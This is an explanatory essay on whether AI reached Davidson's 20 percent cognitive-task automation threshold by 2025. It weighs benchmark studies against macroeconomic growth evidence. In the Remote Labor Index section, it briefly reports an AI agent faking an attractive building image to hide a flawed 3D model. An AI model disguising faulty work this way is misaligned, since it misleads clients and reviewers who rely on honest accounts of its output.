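# Whether AI had reached 20 percent automation of cognitive tasks by 2025

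## What the 20 percent threshold means

The 20 percent threshold is a milestone in forecasting artificial intelligence (AI). AI reaches it when it could readily automate a fifth of the world's cognitive work, with each task weighted by the total pay people earned from it in 2020. Tom Davidson defined the milestone in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (June 2023), a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. His subject was takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having a large effect on the economy to being able to replace all human cognitive work. He measures the length of takeoff as the time AI takes to go from 20 percent to 100 percent automation on this scale.

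So if AI had reached the threshold by the end of 2025, takeoff in Davidson's sense had begun. Some observers think AI was already past 20 percent, some put it in single digits, and some doubt that any one percentage makes sense. A fair part of the disagreement comes from people using different definitions, so Davidson's is worth going through carefully.

### What the threshold does in the model

Davidson's forecasts come from a simulation of the world economy called the Full Takeoff Model. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes its three parts, which cover the production of goods and services, research on computer hardware, and research on AI software. Each part uses some mix of people, equipment and AI. As AI improves, it takes over more tasks in all three, which speeds up research and makes AI improve faster still. The model estimates when AI could automate all cognitive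 labour, and how much earlier it could automate 20 percent.

Davidson also uses the threshold to estimate how much training AI needs to do larger shares of cognitive tasks. He estimates the training needed for 20 percent of tasks and for all of them, then interpolates for every percentage in between, as he explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a plain-language post about the draft. The whole curve therefore depends partly on the 20 percent point, and moving that point changes how early in the simulation AI starts to help with its own development.

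Davidson measures the gap between 20 percent and full automation in effective compute, which is the computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to those of 2020. The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. In Davidson's example, if the algorithms of 2025 got as much out of one FLOP as those of 2020 got out of ten, each 2025 FLOP would count as ten. Effective compute grows when developers spend more, when a dollar buys more computation and when algorithms improve, and these factors multiply. The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20 percent of them. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times, though he finds anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. He illustrates the gap with the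 roboticist Hans Moravec's image of a landscape with arithmetic in the lowlands and science and art on the peaks, where water rises as AI improves. If area represents pay, the gap is how much further the water has to rise between covering a fifth of the land and covering all of it.

Nobody has measured how much more effective compute full automation would take than 20 percent automation. In the slides for a talk, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson lists reasons to guess that the gap is small and reasons to guess that it is large. Automating only a fifth of a job is hard in practice, which suggests that AI able to do that much would be nearly good enough to do the rest. But the economy contains a huge variety of tasks, and AI suits some far better than others, so it might automate the easiest fifth long before it could do the remainder. In that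 case, AI could have passed 20 percent by 2025 while full automation was still a long way off in effective compute.

### The definition, clause by clause

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the brain does. Because it includes everything the brain does, the definition covers much more than office work. In his example of a plumber fixing a leak, taking in the sights and sounds, choosing a plan and deciding what to do from second to second are all cognitive tasks, and only the purely physical part is not. A system that could do all of a lawyer's on-screen work but could not direct a plumber's hands would therefore leave some cognitive tasks undone, and a study of desk jobs alone covers only some of them.

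The tasks are also small. In the full version of his research, the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson gives examples such as proofreading a document, checking a mathematical proof or giving medical advice, but says that even these are too coarse. He says the count should use the lowest level of subtask, to avoid having to decide how to count a task that AI can only partly perform.

Each task then gets a weight:

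weight of task T = (pay that all people earn while doing T) ÷ (pay that all people earn)

For each person, the pay earned on a task is the time spent on it multiplied by hourly pay. Suppose an economy has two workers, each working 40 hours a week. A clerk on $20 an hour spends 10 hours coding invoices, and a lawyer on $100 an hour spends 2 hours checking bills. Each task accounts for $200 of the $4,800 total weekly pay, or about 4 percent, even though the clerk's takes five times as long. A percentage of hours or of the number of tasks can therefore be quite different from a percentage of pay.

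The weights stay fixed at their 2020 values. An hour of work in a rich country counts for more than the same hour in a poor one, because it earns more. A pupil's essay and bookkeeping that ordinary software already did in 2020 both count for nothing, because nobody was paid to do them, so automating them doesn't add to AI's share. When AI automates a task and the pay for it collapses, the task keeps its old weight. Otherwise, AI's share could fall even as it automated more tasks. The drawback, acknowledged in a footnote to Open Philanthropy's edition of the report, is that new tasks appear every year, some of them because of AI, and the 2020 weights leave them out.

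"Readily" means that organisations would profit from doing the engineering and rearranging their work so that AI can perform the task, and that they could finish within a year if they made it one of their priorities. A task therefore counts if AI could do it after three months of routine integration work, even if no firm has done that work yet, but not if AI could do it only after years of reorganisation.

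Davidson mostly ignores the cost of running the AI once it is deployed, based on a rough calculation in the *Takeoff speeds report*. A chip that performs about 10^14 operations a second rented for about $1 an hour, and a common estimate for the human brain is 10^15 operations a second, so ten such chips would match a brain for $10 an hour. He adds that a surge in demand could raise chip prices, and that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run. In that case, he thinks the date that matters is when automating the task becomes profitable, not when AI can first do it.

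Being able to perform a task is also different from automating it. For AI to automate a task, there must be enough computing power to run the copies needed to replace everyone who does it. If people worldwide wrote a billion emails a day, AI would have to be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones. An AI system that could perform half of all cognitive tasks would automate practically none of them if the world had only enough chips to run a single copy. In Davidson's simulations, however, a shortage of chips for running AI rarely holds automation back, and accounting for it usually moves the results by less than a year.

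The 20 percent threshold concerns what AI could do. Davidson separates capabilities takeoff, the growth of AI's abilities, from impact takeoff, the growth of its effects on the world, and the threshold belongs to capabilities takeoff. He treats regulation and caution as slowing impact. This suggests that a task still counts towards the 20 percent if only a legal ban stops AI from taking it over, though legal obstacles are not always easy to distinguish from unprofitable workflows.

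### Why 20 percent, and not 5 or 50

Davidson calls the choice of 20 percent "fairly arbitrary" and says he knows of no very principled way to pick either the start or the end of takeoff. Five percent would be too low because a few isolated successes could produce it. For example, automated driving could take over a good deal of paid work without showing that AI in general had become very capable. Fifty percent would be too high because AI might already be transforming the economy by then, and measuring from that point would miss much of takeoff.

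Isolated successes in a few large categories, such as software, customer support and routine paperwork, could still account for much of the 20 percent. But several would have to happen at once, and a breakthrough in one occupation would not be enough. Davidson separately measures the time AI takes to go from automating 20 percent to 100 percent of the cognitive tasks in AI software and hardware research, which he expects to be automated sooner than the wider economy. Heavy automation of programming in 2025 could therefore meet the 20 percent threshold for that research without meeting it for the economy as a whole.

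He also considered using economic growth, for instance the years between world output growing by 5 percent a year and by 30 percent. Anyone with access to national accounts can measure that, but growth can lag far behind AI's abilities when regulation, missing equipment or slow adoption hold it back. His slides include another way to avoid an arbitrary starting point, which is to describe the world one, two, five and ten years before full automation. That works in a simulation, where the end date is known, but someone in 2025 couldn't use it to tell how far automation had progressed.

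### The threshold in dollars

A percentage of cognitive tasks is hard to picture, so Davidson converts it into money. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and about half of that goes to workers as pay. One percent of the half is $500 billion, and 20 percent is $10 trillion. AI at the threshold could thus add something like $10 trillion a year to world output, provided that firms deployed it everywhere it was profitable. (By the same arithmetic Davidson put the AI of 2023 below 1 percent.)

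The $10 trillion figure is best taken as an order of magnitude. He says it is a little high because total pay includes pay for physical labour, which AI without a body does not replace. But it may be low because AI that is cheap to run would probably produce more than the people it replaced, and because it would speed up investment and the growth of technology. These upward corrections could be large. In a version of his model without machinery and buildings, automating 20 percent of tasks multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2. The lower figure comes from workers moving to the other 80 percent of tasks (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25), and the higher one from AI doing far more of the automated tasks than people did.

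The figure is the value that AI could add if firms used it wherever doing so was profitable, not a forecast of sales. AI companies' revenue could fall far short of it, either because firms have not deployed the AI or because competition leaves most of the benefit with customers.

### One task, four claims

Much of the confusion about the threshold comes from claims that sound alike but mean different things. Invoice coding can illustrate the differences. When a firm receives a bill for printer paper, someone has to decide which account to assign the cost to in the general ledger, the firm's main financial record.

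The task appears in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which researchers often use to estimate how much work AI could affect. O*NET covers more than 900 occupations and contains over 19,000 task statements. Its entry for *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* includes "Code documents according to company procedures" and matching order forms with invoices. Each task has an importance rating, which is 83 out of 100 for coding documents. The entry does not give the hours or pay that go to each task, so anyone who wants Davidson's weights has to estimate them.

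A researcher might first claim that coding invoices is exposed to AI, meaning that someone has read a description of the task and judged that AI could speed it up or take it over. This is easy to judge for a language model, a system that reads and writes text, because the input is a document and the output is a code. But the rater never sees an invoice, and the phrase "according to company procedures" in the description may cover a page of simple rules or twenty years of local exceptions. Accuracy also matters in this work, and 81 percent of the clerks in O*NET's survey said that being exact is extremely important in their job. A task can therefore be exposed even if AI still gets too many of the actual invoices wrong.

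A stronger claim is that AI passes a test on the task. *Better Bill GPT* (2025) comes close to such a test for a related job, checking lawyers' bills. The best language models correctly decided whether to approve an invoice up to 92 percent of the time, compared with at most 72 percent for experienced lawyers. The gap was wider on classifying single lines of a bill, where the top models reached an F-score of 81 percent and the best group of people reached 43 percent (the F-score falls when a reviewer misses items or flags the wrong ones). The models cost a few cents per invoice, compared with $4.27 for the people.

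These results are strong, and accuracy is not the obstacle, but they do not show that a firm could readily automate the work. Running a model on one bill costs roughly a few cents. The firm would also have to connect the model to its payment system, give it the details of side agreements that exist only in somebody's inbox, and decide who answers the supplier when the model rejects a charge. If that costs more than it saves, or takes more than a year, the task is not readily automatable even though the model passed the test. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026), a study of ledger coding under British accounting standards, raises another difficulty. It accepts that some large language models could do the coding well, but expects that auditors and regulators may eventually want to look inside the model, which a closed commercial system does not permit.

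Now suppose the obstacles are modest. A supplier can connect a model to the firm's accounts in three months, and the savings exceed the cost. AI could then readily automate the firm's invoice coding, and the task counts towards the 20 percent if the same is true wherever people do this work and there are enough chips to do it. The task still counts if the firm has not automated it a year later, whether because the owner trusts the clerk or because the budget has gone on a new warehouse.

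Automation in practice means that AI is doing work the firm would otherwise have paid somebody to do. Even this is hard to measure. When O*NET asks clerks how automated their job is, 21 percent answer "highly", 27 percent "moderately" and 35 percent "not at all", but the question does not separate AI from the accounting software that offices have used for decades.

Davidson's threshold concerns what AI could readily automate, but the available data mostly measure something else. Exposure studies rate descriptions of tasks, and benchmarks test AI on samples of work under tidy conditions. Surveys of working time, company revenues and employment figures record what has already happened. Ready automation falls between these two kinds of evidence. It depends on what would happen if firms made automation a priority, which statisticians cannot observe directly. Davidson acknowledges in his full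 report that the measures are mostly not straightforward to take and are "at some risk of involving made-up concepts derived from a growth ...".

The share of cognitive work that AI could readily automate can't be observed directly, but related measures put some limits on it. Firms seldom keep paying for automation that loses money, so the share of work that AI has already automated is usually a floor. Exposure estimates and test results are usually a ceiling, because AI that fails on clean samples of work is unlikely to manage messy ones. Neither limit is strict, since some firms run AI at a loss in the hope that it will improve, and a test of last year's model can understate what this year's could do. The larger problem for 2025 is that the floor and the ceiling are far apart, and 20 percent falls between them.

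### What "by 2025" means

The cutoff is the end of 2025, but under Davidson's one-year allowance, AI that existed on 31 December 2025 could count as able to automate a task even if firms needed most of 2026 to put it to work. Evidence from 2026 is therefore relevant when it concerns AI that existed by the cutoff. If a firm spent the spring of 2026 fitting a model from the previous autumn into its accounts department and benefited overall, that is good evidence that AI could already readily automate the task at the end of 2025. A serious attempt with the same model that a firm abandoned after a year would be evidence against this. Success with a model that first appeared in the summer of 2026 does not settle the matter, since the older model might have failed at the same job.

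## The view that AI could already do 20 percent

The case that AI had passed the threshold by the end of 2025 depends on the word "readily" in Davidson's definition. The definition covers tasks that firms could profitably hand over to AI within a year, so slow adoption does not count against the case.

Two large studies of AI's work support this view. In one, people with experience of a job judged AI's answers to thousands of tasks from O*NET. In the other, professionals compared AI's reports, spreadsheets and slides with those of their peers. Neither study was designed to test Davidson's 20 percent threshold, so applying their results to it requires some inference.

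### What experienced workers thought of AI's answers

The broader study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), comes from MIT FutureTech. It started with 18,786 O*NET tasks and kept the 11,768 (62.6 percent) for which GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10 percent of the time. Many of these tasks are only partly text-based.

An O*NET task is a one-line description, so the researchers used GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, to write concrete scenarios of about 150 words that contained all the information needed for an answer. They then collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. US workers on Prolific, an online survey platform, judged the answers. Each judge had at least six months' experience in the occupation and first said whether the scenario was realistic and representative of the task. If it wasn't,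 the researchers replaced it. The researchers did not tell the judges that the answers came from AI.

Each judge scored five answers from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see them. A score of 1 to 3 means the answer needs substantial or complete rework, and 4 to 6 means it is useful after editing. A 7 means the answer is usable as delivered and meets the minimum requirements, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better than that. The researchers counted 7 or more as success, so an answer that needed even minor edits was a failure.

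The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 evaluations. Across all models, including small and old ones, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7, about 50 percent scored at least 8, and 27 percent scored 9. Among the best models of each period, success on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Success fell by only 6.6 percentage points when a task took ten times as long.

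These results fit Davidson's definition better than most. The judges decided whether an answer could replace a person's work, a stricter test than whether it would help. The tasks come from nearly the whole range of US occupations, and all 41 models existed before the cutoff. The researchers gave every model the same prompt and default settings, whereas a firm with a year to prepare could adapt the system to its own work.

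The success rate does not measure the share of work that AI could automate. In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Mertens warned against concluding that firms can or should automate a corresponding share of tasks today. The scenarios supplied information that might be scattered across several systems in a real firm, or that the law might stop the firm from sharing. The study also leaves out deployment costs. Mertens and colleagues had made a similar point about jobs in a March 2026 draft, citing sampling problems and the "last mile" costs of fitting a model into a workplace.

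How the failures are spread across tasks also matters. If AI always succeeds at seven tasks in ten and always fails at the rest, it can do 70 percent of the tasks, but if it succeeds seven times in ten at every task, a firm can't hand over any of them without someone checking. The study has at most two scenarios per task, so it can't show which is closer to the truth, but the failures look fairly widespread. Success ranged only from 50 percent in legal work to 69 percent in installation, maintenance and repair (where the scenarios asked for written answers, not repairs). Even in 2025, the best models reached 80 percent success only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less. Much of the case therefore depends on how much work it takes people to catch the mistakes.

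### How AI compared with professionals

Office workers also use files and often spend a day on one document. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues tested AI on such work for OpenAI. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US output and chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then built 1,320 tasks from their own work. Each task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

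For 220 of these tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared unlabelled work by AI and by a person. Each comparison took over an hour. The best model in the first round was Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The graders rated 47.6 percent of its work as good as or better than the professional's. GPT-5 scored 39 percent, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 12.5 percent. (The comparison was not perfectly blind, since graders could sometimes have recognised a model by its style.)

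Work that loses to an experienced professional's may still be good enough to use. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to look at a sample of the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In about 29 percent of their ratings, the experts judged GPT-5's work unfit for use, including 3 percent in which they called it catastrophic. In the rest, they mostly found it acceptable but weaker, and sometimes preferred it. If the sample is typical, about 18 percent of everything GPT-5 produced was unfit for use (29 percent of the 61 percent it lost), and the other 82 percent was usable. The 82 percent figure may be the best single number supporting the view that AI was past the threshold.

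Some of the failures were also easy to fix. Instructions to check its files carefully, which would suit almost any office task, raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points. A firm could add such instructions in an afternoon, well within the year Davidson allows.

Newer models soon did better. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, put GPT-5.2 level with the professionals and said that Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, probably did better still. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, just inside the cutoff. Current scores are less clear. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own variant, GDPval-AA, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led in June 2026, as the newsletter article *Behold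 Mythos!* reported.

Matching professionals in these 44 occupations would not be enough for AI to reach 20 percent. Workers in them earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States, or 6 percent of the $50 trillion that Davidson uses for the world's total pay. The other 14 percentage points would have to come from similar work in other countries and from other occupations.

Patwardhan and colleagues also left out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or talking to other people. Their tasks came with detailed instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut these to an average of 42 percent of their original length. It struggled to work out what information it needed, and working that out is often part of the job.

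### From test results to a share of work

A rough way to turn these results into a share of work is to multiply three numbers:

share AI could automate ≈ text share × success rate × checkable share

The text share is the share of pay for cognitive tasks that goes to text-based tasks. The success rate is how often AI does those tasks acceptably. The checkable share is the share of that successful work, weighted by pay, where checking the output costs less than doing the task. Nobody has measured all three by Davidson's criteria, but the two studies help narrow them down.

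The nearest figure for the text share is the 62.6 percent of O*NET tasks that passed the MIT filter, which counts tasks without weighting them by pay. The share of cognitive pay could be higher, because desk work tends to pay well and Davidson leaves out purely physical tasks. It could also be lower, because a task passed the filter if AI could save as little as a tenth of the time, and the rest of the task may be work like inspecting a machine or calming a patient. Davidson also counts the second-to-second decisions of plumbers and drivers, and he includes the whole world, where a larger share of workers do manual work than in the United States. Any estimate of the text share from 30 to 60 percent is defensible.

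A success rate of 70 percent is a fair estimate for the best models of late 2025 if the work only has to be minimally sufficient. The estimate should be lower if the work has to match an average worker's. Weighting by pay would probably lower it too, since Mertens and colleagues found below-average success in several well-paid fields, including law, engineering, computing and management. A range of 50 to 70 percent seems reasonable.

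The checkable share is the most uncertain. In GDPval, an expert took 109 minutes on average to review a model's work and 404 minutes to do the task, so checking took 27 percent as long. Reviewing cost $86 and doing the task cost $361, while running GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per task. Checking is usually cheaper than doing, but the difference varies widely by task. A clerk can check a draft letter at a glance, whereas a lawyer checking a legal opinion may have to repeat the research. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, though avoiding them may be the main reason to check.

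Checking can become a burden even when each check takes little effort. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything produced by their AI agents, which are models that carry out a job step by step with software tools. These staff may still get far more done than they could alone, so the finding doesn't show that checking takes more effort than doing the work, but it does suggest that a firm can't ignore the effort of checking.

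The table shows how the estimate changes with different values.

| Text share of cognitive pay | Success rate | Checkable share | Share AI could automate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 80% | 34% |
| 50% | 70% | 60% | 21% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 18% |
| 40% | 70% | 60% | 17% |
| 30% | 50% | 50% | 8% |

None of these rows is unreasonable, and they fall on both sides of 20 percent. If half of cognitive pay goes to text-based tasks and AI succeeds at 70 percent of them, the total reaches 20 percent only if checking is worthwhile for at least 57 percent of the successful work. If less than about 29 percent of cognitive pay goes to text-based tasks, the total stays below 20 percent at that success rate even if every answer is worth checking.

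The formula is generous in one respect, because it treats a task as fully automated even if someone spends a quarter of the original time checking the result. A stricter version subtracts the time spent on checking and on redoing failures:

labour removed from a task ≈ success rate − (time to check ÷ time to do)

If AI succeeds at 70 percent of tasks and checking its work takes 27 percent of the labour (GDPval's figure), AI removes 43 percent of the labour. If such tasks account for half of cognitive pay, that is about 21 percent of all cognitive work. With 60 percent success, the share is about 16 percent. If every piece of work has to match an experienced professional's, the success rate is GPT-5's win rate of 39 percent, and the share falls to 6 percent.

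The stricter version probably goes too far. It assumes that people discard every failed answer and start again, when correcting a draft is often quicker. Managers also check work by people, so some of the checking is not extra work. Since Davidson counts the smallest subtasks, writing a draft can count as automated even if a person still has to review it. Even so, the two calculations give similar answers for similar assumptions. An estimate a little above 20 percent for 2025 requires no extreme values, but it assumes that about half of pay for cognitive work is for text tasks and that the standard is closer to "good enough" than to "as good as an expert".

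### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index gives a far lower figure for the same autumn. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and the data company Scale AI launched it in October 2025 to test whether AI could complete real freelance jobs from start to finish. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes how it works. The index consists of 240 projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork in 23 fields, including architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Human reviewers compare the result with a professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

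The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects, or six of the 240. By July 2026 the highest success rate was 16.1 percent, achieved by Claude Fable 5, according to the AI research newsletter Import AI (2026). In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for the new model, about twice GPT-6 Astra's 20.8 percent.

Fable 5.2's score of 41.3 percent shows how quickly AI improved in 2026, but the model did not exist at the cutoff, so its score can't show what AI could do in 2025. Some of the rise came from better systems built around the models. In the July round, a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. A firm could have built something similar around a 2025 model within the year that Davidson allows, but it would probably not have helped much, since GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, scored only 6.3 percent in the same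 round.

In autumn 2025 the best AI equalled or beat professionals on nearly half of the GDPval tasks, yet could complete only one freelance project in forty. One reason is that GDPval describes its tasks in detail, while freelancers get underspecified briefs from clients, as Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on AI and the economy, notes. Another reason is that many of the freelance projects involve 3D models, drawings, video or sound, which AI in 2025 handled much less well than text and office documents.

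The scoring also differs, because one bad component can make a whole project fail. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a bathroom project that requires a floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and photorealistic images, all based on a scanned plan, site photos and measurements. An agent that gets the layouts right but the images wrong fails the project. In Davidson's count, the layouts could still be automatable if a designer could profitably leave them to AI and make the images without it.

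For this reason, 2.5 percent is the wrong success rate for the formula, which concerns single tasks in text. But the index does support leaving non-text work out, because AI could finish very little of it in 2025. It also gives some reason to doubt that the checkable share is high. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 made a flawed 3D model of a building and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the building. A reviewer who looked only at the picture might have approved the work. 新智元 reported that when the Center for AI Safety tried AI reviewers in place of people, the AI reviewers overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. So even in 2026, a firm could not safely have relied on AI to check such work.

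### Epoch AI's objection

In a February 2026 Epoch AI essay, the researcher Anson Ho questioned whether GDPval is a good guide to job automation. He argued that models had equalled professionals on the test while AI's effect on the economy remained small, so the score was not an early sign of automation. He thinks the problem is how researchers build such tests. They need tasks they can run and grade quickly, so they favour tidy assignments with a clear end, unlike a lot of real work.

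The small economic effect is weak evidence against the 20 percent view, because GPT-5.2 was about two months old when the essay appeared and "readily" gives firms a year to adapt. Ho's point about tidy tasks is more serious, because it concerns what AI can do. If GDPval leaves out the hardest parts of a job, then matching professionals on it is little evidence that AI can do those parts, however long firms have to adapt.

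Ho tried to hand three pieces of his own work to AI. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, built a working web page for an economic model, but many of the page's predictions were far from the original model's. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted an article, but even after two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch. The third task was moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes Ho around two hours. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text to one of the websites but made up the footnotes.

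Ho spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each attempt, so he didn't show what a firm could achieve with a year of preparation. But newer models also failed in a larger trial, which gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of Epoch's requirements for its employees. The work on every task would still have needed revision or been unusable. In a follow-up that included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, Hong (2026) found that none of the models met the standard either (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

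Eleven tasks at one research organisation can't represent the world's cognitive work, and much paid work is more routine than Epoch's. The trial does show how AI can be useful for many parts of a job without being able to take over a whole assignment. Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Fable 5.1 came too late to count for 2025, but making a chart is the kind of small task Davidson has in mind, and AI could do it while failing at all the larger assignments in the trial.

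## The view that automation was still in single digits

The case for a single-digit share rests on evidence from the whole economy rather than from trials like Epoch's. If AI had taken over a fifth of cognitive work, the change should have been noticeable in output, productivity or employment.

Economists have looked for such a change and found little. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the US evidence in a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, doing most of the analysis in June 2026, half a year after the cutoff. AI's effect on aggregate productivity appeared small, and its labour market effects were small and somewhat mixed. Most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Productivity growth had picked up in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate the spread of generative AI.

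How much this counts against the 20 percent view depends on how large a change 20 percent automation should produce.

### How much output should rise

Davidson's estimate that 20 percent automation multiplies output by 1.25 to about 2 comes from a general formula. If output starts at 1 and AI automates a share x of all tasks, output rises to somewhere between these two values:

lowest = 1 ÷ (1 − x)

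highest = 1 ÷ (1 − x)^(1 + 1/(−ρ))

The lowest value can be illustrated with 100 workers spread evenly over 100 tasks. If AI takes over 20 of the tasks, the 100 workers can spread over the other 80, which puts 1.25 workers on each. Output then rises by a factor of 1.25, as long as AI keeps up on its 20 tasks.

The highest value assumes unlimited AI on the automated tasks. How much the extra AI helps depends on ρ (rho), which measures how well doing more of one task makes up for doing too little of another. When ρ is far below zero, extra AI hardly helps, just as extra proofreading hardly helps if nobody writes more to proofread. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5. At that value, 1/(−ρ) is 2 and the exponent is 3, so automating 20 percent of tasks could raise output to 1.25³, or about 1.95, times its old level.

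The table applies the formula to several shares. The last column shows how much growth AI would have added each year if all the automation had happened between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025.

| Share of tasks automated | Lowest rise in output | Highest rise in output | Extra growth per year, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 0.3% to 1% |
| 5% | 5% | 17% | 1.7% to 5.3% |
| 10% | 11% | 37% | 3.6% to 11% |
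| 20% | 25% | 95% | 7.7% to 25% |

*Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, a blog post from November 2025, treats Davidson's lowest value, 1 ÷ (1 − x), as the most that automation can add. The post assumes that tasks can't substitute for one another at all. In Davidson's formula, that means a ρ so far below zero that the exponent shrinks to 1 and the highest value falls to the lowest. The argument for single digits needs only the lowest value, so this disagreement doesn't affect it.

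A bigger problem is that this version of the formula leaves out machinery and buildings, so even the lowest value may be too high. Workers receive about 60 percent of US income. If labour's weight in production is the same, a 25 percent increase in effective labour raises output by only about 14 percent (1.25^0.6 = 1.14) until firms invest in more equipment.

A more detailed model gives an even smaller effect. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, simulates the economy up to 2030 under "modest", "substantial" and "extreme" change. In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30 percent of tasks and firms use it in 40 percent of instances of those tasks, so it does or assists with 12 percent of all work. In the extreme scenario, the same calculation gives 30 percent of all work, which the paper describes as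 almost half of today's cognitive work. If the ratio is similar in both scenarios, 12 percent of all work is a little under a fifth of cognitive work, close to Davidson's threshold. Yet GDP in the substantial scenario ends up only 8.3 percent higher than it would be without AI.

The difference arises partly because Davidson's formula counts all tasks, while his threshold counts only cognitive ones. In addition, his simple formula counts the labour AI frees as a gain without subtracting the cost of AI, while the substantial scenario has AI making a task about 36 percent cheaper. A reasonable estimate of the effect of 20 percent automation therefore ranges from about 8 percent of output to well above 25 percent.

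### Three years of ordinary growth

US output per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, as the November 2025 blog post notes, and neither electricity nor the internet changed the trend. Three years at that rate add about 6 percent. If AI had also automated 20 percent of tasks in those years, even Davidson's lowest value would have brought growth to about 10 percent a year, which would have been obvious without a Federal Reserve staff paper.

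The smaller effect in Korinek and colleagues' model, an extra 8.3 percent over three years, would have been easier to miss. But it amounts to 2.7 percent a year, which would still have more than doubled the usual growth per person. That is hard to reconcile with what Carollo and colleagues found.

The formula also works in reverse. If AI had raised output by 1 percent by the end of 2025, which is a generous assumption, Davidson's range implies that it had automated between 0.3 and 1 percent of tasks. Scaling down from the substantial scenario gives about 2 percent of cognitive work. Both calculations put the share that AI had actually automated in the low single digits at most.

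Davidson's simulations also support this view. Five years before AI can readily automate everything, world output doubles every 8.4 years in the median simulation, growing by almost 9 percent a year. Two years before, it doubles every 2.4 years. The median time from 20 percent to full automation is about three years, so in a typical run growth is already extraordinary when AI reaches 20 percent. Davidson warns that these growth rates are too high, because the simulations have no delay between developing AI and using it.

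The data-centre boom complicates the comparison. Carollo and colleagues describe a sharp rise in spending on data centres and their chips, which counts towards GDP whether or not the AI replaces any work. Growth from this spending is therefore not evidence of automation. The boom may reflect what investors believed, though. In Davidson's model, investment takes off when the world "wakes up" to AI's potential, which he assumes happens when AI can readily automate 6 percent of tasks. The boom doesn't show that AI had passed 6 percent, because that threshold is a rough guess and investors were paying for future AI as well as existing AI.

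### What GATE assumes about 2025

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) is a later model of the same process and borrows the idea of an effective FLOP gap from Davidson. In the model, investment buys effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks. Automation raises output, and the economy invests part of the extra output in AI.

In the GATE model, growth becomes dramatic well before full automation. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reported that growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. They then added obstacles to the model: AI developers who capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors who doubt how far automation will go, and workers who can't move to other tasks. Even with these obstacles, growth reached 12 percent a year at 40 percent automation, about as fast as the East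 Asian economies grew at their peak.

GATE's results are a poor guide to the share of tasks automated in 2025. They seem to put it far below 30 percent, because world output was growing by around 3 percent a year, but the model overshoots too far to show how much automation goes with ordinary growth. Its default settings predict 23 percent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely, and an ideal AI investment of $25 trillion in 2025, about fifty times the $500 billion pledged for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. GATE also leaves out the time that firms take to adopt a technology.

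GATE's technical appendix sets the initial share of automated tasks, for the start of 2025, at 10 percent, with a plausible range of 5 to 20 percent. This is not an estimate that AI was halfway to Davidson's threshold, or at it, though someone could cite it as one.

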